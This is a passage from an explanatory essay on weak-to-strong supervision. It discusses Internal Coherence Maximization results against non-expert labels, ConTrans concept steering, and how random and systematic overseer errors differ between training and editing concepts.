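Burns and colleagues suggested checking their analogy by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report a small test with adults in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Five people read pairs of blog posts and judged which one a man had written. They were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, but on only 53.8% of the 48 pairs used as examples for the model. That is about 26 correct labels, or two more than guessing would give on average.

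The model was right about 80% of the time with correct labels, but fell well short of its ability with labels from non-experts. The non-experts failed to bring out what the model knows, but their labels carried almost no information about the correct answers, so we can infer little from this about overseers who are right 70% or 80% of the time.

The model also reached about 80% with no labels from people at all. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has the model label the examples itself and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

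score = α × how well the model can predict each label from the others − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the labels all reflect a single concept that the model understands. The second rules out contradictions, such as judging that post A is more likely than post B to be by a man and also that B is more likely than A. People still supply the task description and the rule about contradictions.

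On a chat preference task, labels from this method worked better than labels from crowdworkers. Each training example had one crowdworker's label, but the researchers judged the results against the majority view of four people, so the crowdworkers' labels may have done worse partly because individuals disagree, not because they lacked knowledge. The researchers also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with and without human labels. The two versions scored about the same on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

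In another test, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. Without labels, the model did no better than guessing. A child who was told the preference could label the poems perfectly, but expertise in poetry wouldn't reveal it. When the wanted concept isn't the one most natural to the model, someone has to point it out, and the person best able to do so is whoever knows what is wanted.

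### Labelling answers and editing concepts

Weak-to-strong experiments mostly supervise answers, so their results don't transfer directly to an overseer who edits concepts. *ConTrans* (2024) comes closer to this case. It computes a concept vector in a weaker model, converts it to fit a stronger model's activations, and uses it to steer the stronger model.

The paper first tests this on emotions. The weaker model supplies a direction for a concept without having to label any answers for the stronger one, much as a person might supply a short description. But a model's activations specify a concept in far more detail than a layperson's sentence does, and most language models probably already represent emotions well.

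Random mistakes also do less harm in training than in editing. In the example with 1,000 photographs, a person who was right 80% of the time produced a perfect student because the random mistakes cancelled out. If the same person overwrites "striped chest" on individual photographs, the mistakes don't cancel out, and the break-even rule for fallible corrections still applies. Weak-to-strong results therefore can't justify letting an error-prone person correct an accurate model's concepts.

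Systematic mistakes do more harm in training than in a single edit. An overseer who overlooks stripes in shadow spoils one answer when editing one photograph, but the same habit in training labels can affect every shadowed bird the model sees afterwards. The mistake may also be harder to notice, because a student trained on answers has no list of concepts to read. The student could identify cows by their pastures and still recover most of the performance gap on photographs with typical backgrounds.

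Labelling concepts for training is the overseer's job that most resembles weak supervision. Park and colleagues trained models to identify birds with 20% of the concept labels flipped. By the measure used here, these models recovered 70% of the gap in concept accuracy between the flawed labels and the ceiling. But they identified far fewer birds correctly than models trained on clean labels, so a model can repair most of the mistakes in its concept labels and still give much worse answers.
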